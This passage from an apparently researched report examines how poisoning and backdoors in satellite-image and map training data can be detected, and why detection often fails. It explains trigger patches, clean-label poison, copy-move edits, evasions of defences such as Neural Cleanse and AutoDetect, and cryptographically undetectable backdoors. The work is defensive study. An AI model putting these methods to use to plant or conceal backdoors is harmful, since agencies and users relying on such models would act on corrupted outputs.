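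That month the agency also announced a competition for $700 million of data-labelling work, according to Federal News Network's *NGA to launch 700m data labeling competition* (2024). With so much labelling outsourced, records of who labelled what would be especially valuable.

A more recent request shows why such records need constant updating. Vance (2026), in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*, reports that NGA asked companies in July for systems to detect changes to the world's maps automatically. The systems should monitor the whole globe, analyse past images on demand, deliver changes as map outlines and keep improving their models. A supplier that keeps retraining a model would need a new manifest for every version to tell which versions were trained on a dataset later found to be tainted. Contracts may set provenance requirements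 that these public summaries leave out.

### Planning for broken cryptography

A satellite archive may outlast the cryptography that protects its records. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so it is unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses affect any of the systems described here. The statement is still a good reason to design records so that their owners can replace the signatures.

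If an attacker learns to forge a type of signature, the images don't change, but signatures of that type no longer show who issued a record. Owners need to sign their records again with a stronger method, ideally before this happens. This is easier if each record names the algorithms it uses, as Copernicus traces do. C2PA maintains lists of supported algorithms and can update them. It also uses trusted time-stamps to show that someone signed a file while their credentials were valid, but owners may have to renew the time-stamps too if these rely on a broken method.

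In 2025, the NSA was already recommending signatures that can resist quantum computers. ESA lists a project, SITH, that authenticates Earth-observation data with hash functions instead of key pairs.

A broken hash function would be harder to deal with than a broken signature method. Signing the old hash again wouldn't help, because an attacker might be able to make a different file that matches it. The owner would have to compute new hashes from the original files, which would be safe only if it still had copies it knew were unaltered.

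## Testing the data and the trained model for poison

People can check by eye whether a few hundred tiles match their labels. For larger datasets, builders can compare sources automatically, use software to find suspicious edits and fake images, or train a model on the data and examine the model for traces of poison.

### When two sensors disagree

Suppose a contractor's training set includes a tile labelled "building", where an optical image from 3 June shows the grey roof of a warehouse about 8 metres high. The contractor compares it with a radar image from 9 June, which shows nothing at that spot. A warehouse usually appears as a bright line in a radar image because a wall and the ground in front of it form a corner that reflects radar waves back to the satellite.

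Someone may have added the warehouse to the optical image or painted its outline on the ground. But there are also innocent explanations:

- The owner demolished the warehouse between the two dates.
- Its walls stand at an angle to the radar beam and reflect most of it away from the satellite.
- It is a plastic greenhouse or a fabric hall, which gives only a weak echo.
- The echo is in a different place. Radar positions objects by their distance from the satellite, so the top of a building appears shifted towards the satellite by h / tan θ, where h is the building's height and θ is the angle between the beam and the vertical. For an 8-metre building and an angle of 35 degrees, the shift is about 11 metres.
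- One of the two images is out of line with the map.

The contractor can test most of these explanations. In a radar image taken from the opposite direction, a shifted echo would move to the other side of the building. Earlier optical images should show the warehouse under construction, because building one takes months. A warehouse that appears complete between two images a week apart is suspicious.

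Shadows can also expose fake buildings. When the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, an 8-metre building casts a shadow 8 / tan 40°, or 9.5 metres, long, which is about 32 pixels in the sharpest commercial images. A roof painted on the ground casts no shadow. Someone could paint a shadow too, but it would not move with the sun. Shadows are weaker evidence against a forger who edits the image file, since a careful one can work out the right length and direction. Elevation data can expose other fakes, such as a lake with a sloping surface or a road that runs straight up a cliff.

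Two sources can agree and both be wrong. For example, a dummy aircraft with a metal frame may look real to both sensors. Software can compare sources over a whole country, but most of the disagreements it finds will have innocent causes, as with the many radar echoes that have no matching ship broadcast.

### A road called Pikachu Pass

Some suspicious map data can be checked only by visiting the place. Facebook cleans OpenStreetMap data before using it in its own maps. *Map Validation at Facebook* (Yunzhi, 2021) reports that software flagged suspicious names and people reviewed them. The team fixed more than 360 cases of vandalism and 16 cases of profanity in names. It removed one flagged name, "Pikachu Pass", after a Pokémon character, from a road.

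A local volunteer objected in the comments that the name might be genuine, then drove there and spoke to the landowner. There was no road. Farmers had once turned their tractors on that strip of land, and the compacted soil was still visible in aerial images. This may be why a student had drawn a road there during a mapping event.

Facebook's check had removed a false name from the map but left a false road that aerial images seemed to confirm. A model that maps roads learns from the line, so the false road was the more harmful error. Cleaning can also put errors back. Another commenter noticed that one of Facebook's corrections seemed to have restored a fake name, perhaps because the team had compared the map with outdated data.

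### Detecting suspicious map edits

OpenStreetMap volunteers submit their edits in bundles called changesets. In *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022) trained a model called Ovid to identify changesets that contain vandalism. It uses information about the changeset (such as how many objects it deletes), the user (such as the age of the account) and each edit (such as whether it changes a name). An attention mechanism gives more weight to the edits that matter most, so one false edit is less likely to be missed among many good ones. But if a changeset has more edits than a set limit (the researchers tried 10, 20 and 30), Ovid uses only the information about the changeset and user.

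To find examples, they searched for corrections made between 2014 and 2019 whose comments mentioned vandalism, and traced them back to the changesets they fixed. They added an equal number of ordinary changesets, for a total of 18,276, and kept a fifth for testing. Ovid found 83% of the vandalism in the test set, and 80% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 20% of the ordinary changesets. Real vandalism is much rarer than in this test, so in practice a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

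Ovid did worse on a separate set of 2,018 changesets, half of which volunteers had identified by hand as vandalism. It found 71% of the vandalism and flagged about 31% of the ordinary changesets. When the researchers made Ovid stricter about what it flagged, 97% of its alarms on the first dataset were correct, but it found only 20% of the vandalism.

Ovid depends heavily on information about users. Without it, accuracy on the hand-picked set fell from 70% to 54%, barely better than guessing. Tempelmeier and Demidova argue that an attacker would need a lot of effort to maintain a convincing account. That effort should deter most pranksters, but a state or a large company could easily keep an account active for a year.

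Their examples are also limited to vandalism that somebody noticed, such as fake towns and advertisements in place of street names. If a poisoner deletes a few farm buildings, the deletion may go unnoticed and never appear in such a dataset, so these scores are weak evidence of how well Ovid would catch it.

### Unfamiliar regions

Tempelmeier and Demidova compared Ovid with OSMWatchman, a tool for finding vandalised buildings. OSMWatchman uses a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its F1 score was 74 out of 100 on the first dataset but only 41 on the hand-picked one.

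OSMWatchman's developers had already found that it worked poorly outside the places where they had trained it. They added fake buildings to maps of four places in France and Germany. After training on Aubervilliers, a dense suburb of Paris, the tool reliably found the fakes there. It did poorly in the German town of Stuhr and found none in Lannilis and Heilsbronn, which are more rural. Training it on both Aubervilliers and Stuhr did not fix this.

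It also raised false alarms even in Pantin, next to Aubervilliers, where it flagged real garden cabins because the map showed them inside a wood. Buildings, mapping habits and official data sources vary from place to place, so something unusual in one town may be normal in another. This is a serious weakness against poisoning, because false edits probably last longest in places with few mappers, where a builder is also least likely to have local examples for training a detector.

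### What "suspicious" meant in Japan

Some tools use fixed rules instead of a trained model. Seto (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha*, collected all 740,038 changesets recorded in Japan from 2022 to 2025. OSMCha had flagged 34.39% of them as suspicious.

The flagged changesets were not confirmed cases of vandalism. The most common reason for a flag was that the mapper was new, which the tool defines as having fewer than five edits or fewer than five days of mapping. Other reasons were that the changeset looked like a bulk import or that the mapper had asked for a review. Careful beginners who asked for help could therefore get two flags.

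The share of flagged changesets fell from 40.7% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, which Seto attributes mainly to changes in the rules. Two rules that had together produced about 20,000 flags a year almost stopped producing any in 2024, while flags based on users' records and the wording of their comments became more common. The falling rate is therefore probably not evidence of cleaner data.

After an earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula in January 2024, many new volunteers helped map the damaged area. OSMCha flagged about 45% of the changesets in Seto's two-month analysis of the response, including more than 7,000 flagged as the work of new mappers. A disaster agency that rejected every flagged changeset would have lost nearly half of the new mapping when it was most useful.

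The tool flagged 15.4% of edits based on field surveys, compared with 38.2% of other edits. Seto treats the lower rate as a sign of quality, but it may also reflect the small size of the survey-based edits, since several of the rules flag large changes. An attacker who made small edits from an established account would trigger few of the rules.

### Detecting synthetic images

Detectors of fake portraits often look for unnatural blinking or skin texture. As *Deepfake Geography* points out, satellite images have neither, so they need their own detectors.

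Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, tested five detectors on aerial and satellite images. Their dataset has 18,410 images, including real ones from six collections and fakes from eight generators. They trained each detector on images from some of the generators and collections, then tested it on images from the same sources and from new ones.

| Detector | Fakes caught, familiar generators | Fakes caught, new generators | Real images flagged, familiar sources | Real images flagged, new sources |
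|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 1% | 18% |
| Co-Spy | 100% | 83% | 10% | 46% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 1% | 7% |
| SimLBR | 95% | 78% | 7% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 75% | 72% | 45% | 32% |

Every detector missed at least 17% of the fakes from new generators. Co-Spy caught the most, but it also flagged nearly half of the real images from new sources. DINOv3-sup, a simple detector that Arndt and colleagues built from a general-purpose vision model, raised the fewest false alarms on new sources but missed 28% of the fakes from new generators.

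False alarms on new sources are a particular problem in GeoAI, because operators keep launching new satellites and changing how they process images. Arndt and colleagues explain that SimLBR is trained to accept only images very similar to the real ones in its training data. It may therefore classify a genuine image from an unfamiliar sensor as fake.

High scores on older datasets can be misleading. AIDE reached 100% accuracy when trained and tested on the FSI dataset, but the same trained detector scored 48% on GDD, slightly worse than guessing. Arndt and colleagues describe FSI's fakes as poor in quality and too similar to one another. FSI is one of the two datasets used in *Deepfake Geography*.

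More data alone does not solve this. Detectors trained on the million images in RSFAKE-1M averaged 63% accuracy on other collections, while those trained on GDD, which has about 2% as many images, averaged 71%. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI-generated images in general and blame a lack of variety in the training fakes. Their method, PROBE, searches a generator for images that the detector gets wrong and trains the detector on them, which improved results on generators not used in training.

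Arndt and colleagues also tested TruFor, a model that marks the edited pixels when a forger has changed only part of a real image. After training on GDD, TruFor reached an F1 score of 0.80 on new images edited in the same ways. A version trained on an older collection scored 0.95 on that collection but 0.27 on GDD.

Objects copied from one part of an image to another were among the hardest edits to locate. An attacker could use this kind of edit to cover a launcher with bare ground from the same image, and every copied pixel would have come from the real sensor. Arndt and colleagues used only one AI tool to fill in edited areas, and did not test the localisation models on types of editing missing from the training data.

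### Looking inside a trained model

Other tests involve training a model on the suspect data and examining its internal representations of the tiles. An attacker might, for example, create a backdoor by adding a white square to some harbour tiles and labelling them "forest".

Activation clustering examines one label at a time. The defender runs every tile labelled "forest" through the model and records the list of numbers it produces just before choosing a label. Software sorts these lists into two groups. If all the tiles show forest, there may be no clear gap between the groups. If 60 of 1,000 tiles are harbours with a white square, they may form a small group of their own, because the model has learned to label them "forest" based on the square. The defender can then look at the tiles in that group and remove the poisoned ones.

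*Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (2023) lists activation clustering among the checks for examples whose labels don't fit their content. In geographic data, a small cluster may be correctly labelled. The 60 tiles could show mangroves or snow-covered spruce. Looking at the images would settle this case, since a harbour doesn't look like a forest, but it would help much less against clean-label poisoning.

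Spectral signatures use the same lists of numbers but give each tile a score. The defender first averages the lists for one label, then finds the direction in which the tiles differ most from that average. Each tile's score is

s = ((r − m) · v)²

where r is the tile's list of numbers, m is the average list and v is the direction of greatest variation. The dot means that the calculation measures only the difference along that direction.

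For example, suppose 95 clean tiles all have a value of 0 along v and five poisoned tiles have a value of 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean tile scores 0.25 and each poisoned tile scores 90.25. The defender removes the tiles with the highest scores and trains the model again. Real data are much less tidy, and the defender has to guess how many tiles to remove. If there is no poison, the method may remove tiles showing rare types of forest, which would make the model worse at recognising those types.

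A defender can also compare the suspect model with an independent one. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. For each training image, the method calculates −ln p for both models, where p is the probability the model assigns to the image's label. Suppose a harbour tile is labelled "forest". If CLIP assigns that label a probability of 2%, the result is 3.9. If the suspect model assigns it 99%, the result is 0.01. A high value for CLIP with a low value for the suspect model suggests that the suspect model has learned a false label.

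The method also checks for clean-label poison by looking for very low values in the suspect model. It may work less well on satellite images because CLIP was trained mainly on ordinary pictures and might give low probabilities to many correct labels for overhead scenes. A model trained on satellite images would be a better comparison, provided it wasn't trained on the same tainted dataset.

Checks that sort examples by label don't work when pretraining uses no labels. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for contrastive learning, the kind of pretraining that gives related images similar descriptions. The method looks for poisoned examples during training, uses those it finds to remove the backdoor, and then continues training on the rest. The paper reports that this works well against backdoors and maintains accuracy on clean data. The makers of a geospatial foundation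 model could intervene at this stage, but a contractor who downloads only the finished weights has no training examples to check.

Contrastive learning can also help to repair a poisoned model. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) observes that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal descriptions. It retrains the model to move the description of a harbour with a white square closer to those of ordinary harbours, which weakens the link between the square and "forest". *Backdoor Defense for Remote Sensing Scene Classification Model Via Distributed Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies contrastive learning to models that classify overhead scenes, the task in the harbour example.

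### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who has a finished model but not its training data can try to work out the trigger from the model itself. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, takes a set of clean images and searches for the smallest patch that would make the model give all of them the same label. It repeats the search for every label. The changed image is

x' = (1 − k)x + kp

where x is the original image, p is the patch pattern, and k is a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. During the search, k can also take values in between. The program adjusts p and k to make the chosen label more likely while keeping the masked area small.

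Without a backdoor, getting the model to classify images of harbours, roads and fields as "forest" should take a large patch. If most labels need a patch of about 200 pixels but "forest" needs only 25, the model probably has a backdoor for "forest". The reconstructed patch may not look exactly like the attacker's white square, but the defender can use it to decide where to look.

According to Abbasi and colleagues, this kind of search and the older data filters work well against a patch that an attacker reuses on many images. They are much less reliable against triggers that change with each image, backdoors written directly into a model's weights, and backdoors inherited from a pretrained encoder. BadBone is an example of the last kind.

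Dräger and colleagues' attack on aerial scenes would also be hard to find this way, because its trigger covers the whole image and it has no single target label. A defender would have to suspect this kind of attack first, then search for a different kind of change. Defenders can't run the search at all if they have only published embeddings and not the model.

A related check tests each image given to the trained model. It makes several altered copies of the image, for example by blending it with other pictures, and compares the labels the model gives them. The labels for an ordinary harbour tile should vary as the other pictures obscure it. If the model labels almost every copy "forest", the image may contain a trigger. This check detects the attack only when someone uses the trigger, so it cannot help check a dataset before training.

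### AutoDetect and military vehicles

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a detector of poisoned images on pictures of military vehicles. They wanted a tool that could check training images for patches without access to the model.

AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The researchers trained it on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but usually makes larger errors on an artificial patch. The program averages these errors over small windows of each image. It flags the image if the worst window's average is unusually high compared with those from a set of clean images. For the military pictures, the clean set contained only 99 images, few enough for people to check by hand.

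The team tested it on two sets of everyday photographs, COCO and VOC2007, and on a collection they had made of 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, mostly taken from the ground. They added a colourful patch, 25 pixels wide, at a random position in images 320 pixels wide. They used each test picture once with the patch and once without.

AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. AutoDetect's AUROC was 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on VOC2007 and 0.941 on the military images. On the military images, PAD, an existing tool for locating patches, reached 0.902, and PaDiM, a tool for finding faults in factory products, reached only 0.538.

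AUROC doesn't give the number of false alarms, which depends on how strict the user makes the detector. For VOC2007, the researchers also report 95% accuracy at one setting. Half of the test images were clean, so AutoDetect flagged at most about 10% of the clean ones at that setting.

The results depended strongly on the size of the patch:

| Patch width (pixels) | AUROC with 25-pixel windows | AUROC with windows as wide as the patch |
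|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.503 | 0.632 |
| 15 | 0.527 | 0.831 |
| 20 | 0.802 | 0.913 |
| 25 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 40 | 0.951 | 0.986 |

These figures are for COCO. With the standard windows, AutoDetect did little better than guessing on patches 10 or 15 pixels wide. A defender could change the window size, but wouldn't normally know how big the attacker's patch was. A patch showing a banana with a white border was harder to detect than a checkerboard patch.

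Attack experiments by Liezenga and colleagues cast some doubt on their own suggestion that very small patches may be too weak to matter. The researchers poisoned 30% of the military training pictures by adding a patch and changing the labels to "military truck", and counted the attack as successful when the trained model mistook a patched test image for that class. Against YOLOv10, a common object detector, the 10-pixel patch succeeded 39.4% of the time, more than any larger patch at that poisoning rate.

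However, the patch may not have caused these errors. In many cases, the models mislabelled clean images as military trucks just as frequently, probably because so many training labels were wrong. The highest success rate, 52.2%, came from a different detector with 40% of its training data poisoned, but its F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop that an engineer would probably notice. The experiment shows that AutoDetect can find patches, but the attack was a poor example of a hidden backdoor.

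The team did not train a new model after removing the flagged images, so it is unclear how much protection AutoDetect would give. They also did not photograph real patches in the field or try other patch-based attacks. They did not test poisoning without patches, which includes blended triggers like the one Dräger and colleagues used, and they expected AutoDetect to do badly against it.

Liezenga and colleagues did not test AutoDetect on satellite images, where the strong, regular patterns of runway numbers, helipads and sports courts might cause false alarms. AutoDetect would also miss the relabelled port, because it doesn't check labels.

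## Why some poisoning escapes detection

Better software could fix some detection failures, such as AutoDetect's weakness against small patches. But even an excellent detector can miss poison that is very rare or looks like a real change on the ground, and there may be no practical test for some backdoors.

### How many tiles an audit needs

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 tiles in a dataset of a million, and a reviewer checks 1,000 tiles at random. Assume the reviewer recognises every poisoned tile on sight. The chance of finding at least one is

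1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1000 ≈ 22%

For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to check about 12,000 tiles. At 30 seconds each, that is 100 hours of work, which many builders could manage.

Recognising the poison is the harder part. If the reviewer notices only one in ten of the poisoned tiles they view, they must check about 120,000 tiles, which takes 1,000 hours, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the poison is invisible and the labels are correct, checking all million tiles by eye would find nothing.

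Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack a language model. Nobody knows whether 250 poisoned tiles would be enough for a model trained on satellite images, and an attack might need more.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. A reviewer who sees no poison in 1,000 tiles can be 95% confident only that less than about 0.3% of the dataset is poisoned. In a dataset of a million tiles, that could still mean almost 3,000 poisoned ones. An audit that does find poison can still miss most of it. If 250 of the million tiles were poisoned, a sample of 12,000 would contain three of them on average, and the builder would still have to trace the rest, perhaps through a shared supplier.

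Knowing which district is poisoned greatly reduces the number of tiles a reviewer must check. If all 250 poisoned tiles are in one district of 5,000 tiles, checking 59 random tiles there gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the reviewer doesn't know which of 200 such districts is poisoned, checking 59 tiles in each means checking 11,800, almost as many as in the original audit.

### When most alarms are false

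Software can check every item, but it also raises false alarms. Mapbox reported reviewing 70,000 map changes and blocking about 50 incidents of vandalism on an average day in 2018. Assume for simplicity that each incident was one change. A detector that caught 99% of malicious changes and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would then flag 49.5 malicious changes and 699.5 ordinary ones a day, so only 6.6% of its alarms would be correct.

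Reviewing the alarms at two minutes each would take 25 hours a day, or the work of about three people. A large company could pay for that, but reviewers who see 14 false alarms for every real one may start approving changes out of habit. This might help explain why a Mapbox reviewer approved the false New York label, though Gundersen gives no reason for the mistake.

Most of the 50 malicious changes would probably be pranks. If only one change in 70,000 were a deliberate attempt to poison a model, about one alarm in 700 would be real.

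Ovid, the vandalism detector from Tempelmeier and Demidova's study, would do worse than this imaginary one. At its strictest setting, 97% of its alarms were correct in a test where half of the changesets were vandalism. With the same error rates on 70,000 changes, 50 of them malicious, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and 430 false ones.

A second test could remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the hypothetical detector but made unrelated mistakes, it would narrow the 749 flagged changes to about 49 malicious ones and seven ordinary ones. In practice, the mistakes are often related because something unusual on the ground can set off both tests.

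### Real changes that look like poison

Checks for poisoned data can also flag real changes on the ground. Comparisons with the map and with older images would flag a new warehouse, and a search for unusual tiles would too if the building looks unlike anything nearby. A flood that turns fields into a lake for a week would also look suspicious. Comparing images from the same month in different years helps with seasonal changes, such as flooded rice fields, but not with one-off events.

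War makes mismatches between building outlines and imagery common. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) used building outlines compiled from OpenStreetMap and Microsoft data. It warns that the OpenStreetMap outlines may be out of date because people have demolished old buildings or put up new ones. An outline around bare ground could therefore be a false label, an outdated one, or evidence of an attack on the building. Deleting every such tile would remove many of the examples that a damage-mapping model most needs.

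*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a defender cannot distinguish poisoned data from natural data without making assumptions about the data or the attack. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures. Since some real cat pictures include hats, there is no general basis for a detector to flag the altered ones as poison.

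A model can also learn triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model label the whole picture "tennis ball". Something similar could happen in disaster mapping. After a storm, people cover broken roofs with blue tarpaulins, and annotators correctly label those buildings "damaged". A model might learn to treat any blue tarpaulin as damage, so someone could make it label an intact house "damaged" by covering the roof with one. The model would have a weakness much like a backdoor, although all its training data were genuine.

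*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in clean models. This weakens the evidence of poisoning that tools such as Neural Cleanse provide. If a small patch makes a model label everything "forest", the model has a real weakness, but this doesn't prove that anyone poisoned it.

Khaddaj and colleagues found that each defence they examined relies on an assumption that an attacker can violate. Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on the poisoned examples forming a separate group inside the model, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. Their own method, which they report works well against standard attacks, relies on the trigger being the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the feature for which an extra example changes the model's predictions most. In satellite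 images, however, the strongest feature might be snow or a common roofing material rather than the trigger.

### Places with few reference data

Builders could settle many of these doubts with reliable reference data, but such data are unevenly spread. *GeoMeld* (2026), a paper on a global training dataset, describes a clear bias towards North America and Europe in current archives of Earth observations. The dataset includes extra sites in Africa, South America and Asia to offset this bias. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) notes that reference data are often clustered in some areas and missing from others.

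This clustering can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a team has measured forest biomass at 1,000 points, mostly near roads. If it picks 200 at random for testing, most will be close to training points, so the test mainly measures how well the model works near roads. In spatial validation, the team instead holds back whole areas for testing.

The choice between random testing and spatial validation can considerably change how well a model appears to perform. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of nematodes (tiny worms). Its R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the model explains, was 0.46 with random testing but 0.19 with spatial validation. For a map of leaf area relative to leaf weight, the figures were 0.62 and 0.30.

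Gaps in training data make poison harder to recognise. If a model does much worse in a remote district than on randomly chosen test points, someone may have poisoned the data for that district, or the model may simply have had no training examples nearby. Random testing can also miss poison, because test points close to poisoned training points may have the same false labels.

Researchers disagree about whether random testing or spatial validation is better. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a case in which random testing gave results up to 40% more optimistic than spatial validation. It also cites work showing that spatial validation can make a map look much less accurate than it is. This happens when the held-back areas are farther from the training data than most of the places the model will map.

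Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing test points whose distances from the training data match those of the places the model will map. They argue that this gives the most reliable estimates across different situations. Both papers acknowledge that the best option is a new sample in which every place has a known chance of selection. That would also help against poison, since an attacker couldn't predict which places the team would check. But someone has to collect the sample, and the team may not be able to reach some places.

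Even field data contain mistakes. *Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data* (2026) points out that people may misremember facts or give answers that make them look good, and that a harvest sample from part of a field misses variation in the rest. If a farmer's record disagrees with a crop label, either could be wrong.

### When nobody can visit

In July 2025, the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT, 2025) used satellite images to identify 192,812 damaged or possibly damaged structures in Gaza, about 78% of all structures there. It classed 31,429 of them only as "possibly damaged". UNOSAT called the analysis preliminary and said nobody had yet validated it in the field, and it repeated this warning in its October assessment (2025).

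Building damage maps are valuable for relief work, but if they were used as training labels, an attacker could change a few hundred buildings from "moderately damaged" to "possibly damaged" and the errors would look like honest uncertainty. There is also little to compare such labels with. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (2024) reported no known open dataset with labelled war damage.

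Satellite images can replace a site visit, but access to them can also be cut off. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that the American company Planet imposed a two-week delay on its images of the Middle East in March 2026, after the war with Iran began. Vantor, the other major American supplier, was also delaying or blocking images. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that Planet then restricted images of Iran and much of the surrounding region indefinitely, citing a request from the US government.

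Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN that a two-week delay makes it harder to establish facts while events are still unfolding. Dataset builders have the same problem. If a tile shows a new crater and the next independent image is unavailable, they can't tell whether the crater is real.

Free images can fill only part of the gap. TheWrap's report includes a picture of a burning oil depot in Oman, made with data from Europe's Sentinel satellites during the war. Sentinel images can confirm a large fire, but at 10 metres per pixel they are too coarse to show a hole in a roof.

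Sometimes the evidence needed to check a label arrives only after a model has been trained. Кенер (2026) reports in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* that Planet reopened access in July to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. A builder who had marked doubtful labels as provisional could have checked them then, but a model trained in April would already have learned from them. Continued access was also uncertain. In November, Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, relayed a New York Times report of new government pressure on satellite companies to withhold detailed images.

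### What "undetectable" means

More evidence would not necessarily expose a backdoor planted by whoever trains the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering the application slightly.

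Under one formal definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An efficient program is, roughly, one whose running time doesn't grow too fast as the problem gets larger. The definition also depends on whether the tester can see the model's weights or only its answers.

The researchers first consider a tester who sees only the model's answers. They add a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature, so testing the model on millions of images would not reveal the backdoor. This works for any model, provided that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most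 cryptography assumes. However, someone who examined the model's weights might find the signature check, because the researchers did not try to hide it.

Their stronger result covers a tester who has both the weights and the training data, but it applies only to some simple networks. One of them chooses between two answers according to the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input as a list of numbers. An honest trainer picks the lists gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random, and the network learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks the gᵢ so that adding a secret list s to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. That reverses the sign of every term, so the network changes its answer. The gᵢ look random to anyone who doesn't know s. Distinguishing them from random lists would mean solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are too hard for any practical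 computer.

This backdoor has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees the same input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find s, then use it on any other input. The attacker also has to edit the image file, as with the digital triggers tested on satellite images.

### Why the trainer matters more than the supplier

In the stronger result, the training data are clean and the dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. A contractor who trains a model for a disaster agency could do this, but a company that only sells tiles to the agency could not. Even if the agency demanded cryptographic proof that the contractor ran the agreed program on the agreed data, the contractor could still plant the backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

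Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because methods such as spectral signatures could reveal it. They did not prove this, and many attacks evade those methods in practice. Poison from a data supplier may therefore go unnoticed, but the paper's result doesn't show that it is impossible to detect.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended the theory to some deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They also describe a flaw in the cosine backdoor that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that are more effective than the attacker's.

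One kind of backdoor lets the trainer who planted it alter any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. In principle, the trainer could use it to make a changed scene look unchanged to the model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could do only slightly better than guessing at whether the model has a backdoor. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most roughly √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For a 10,000-fold reduction, that limit is about 0.01.

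The proof applies only to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much. Most image models learn their first layer, so the proof doesn't cover them. The attacker is again the trainer, who tampers only with the first layer's random numbers.

### Learning the trigger from examples

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on the backdoors a data supplier can plant. It considers an attacker who can influence training only by putting false labels on images that contain a trigger. For the backdoor to work on new images, the model has to learn the rule that decides which images contain the trigger. A defender with the same number of correctly sorted examples, some with the trigger and some without, could repeat the training and learn the rule too. The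 attacker therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on just one position in the list, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy after training on 10,000 triggers. The defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that was hard to learn, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

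The defender still needs examples that contain the trigger. An agency that found several marked roofs after an attack could use them to work out what other markings would activate the backdoor, but before the attack it might have no examples. Kaneko also used an existing tool to search backdoored models for likely triggers. The tool worked well for simple triggers but mostly failed when a trigger required ten separate pieces of text.

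Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes cases where the attacker carefully adjusts the training images to suit the trigger, as in the more elaborate clean-label attacks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to hand washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

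The simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some pairs. To add 40 and 25 safely, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program for 40 + 7 and 25 − 7. The user then asks it to add the results, 47 and 18, and gets 65. After repeating this with other random numbers, the user takes the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 40 + 25 has little effect, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

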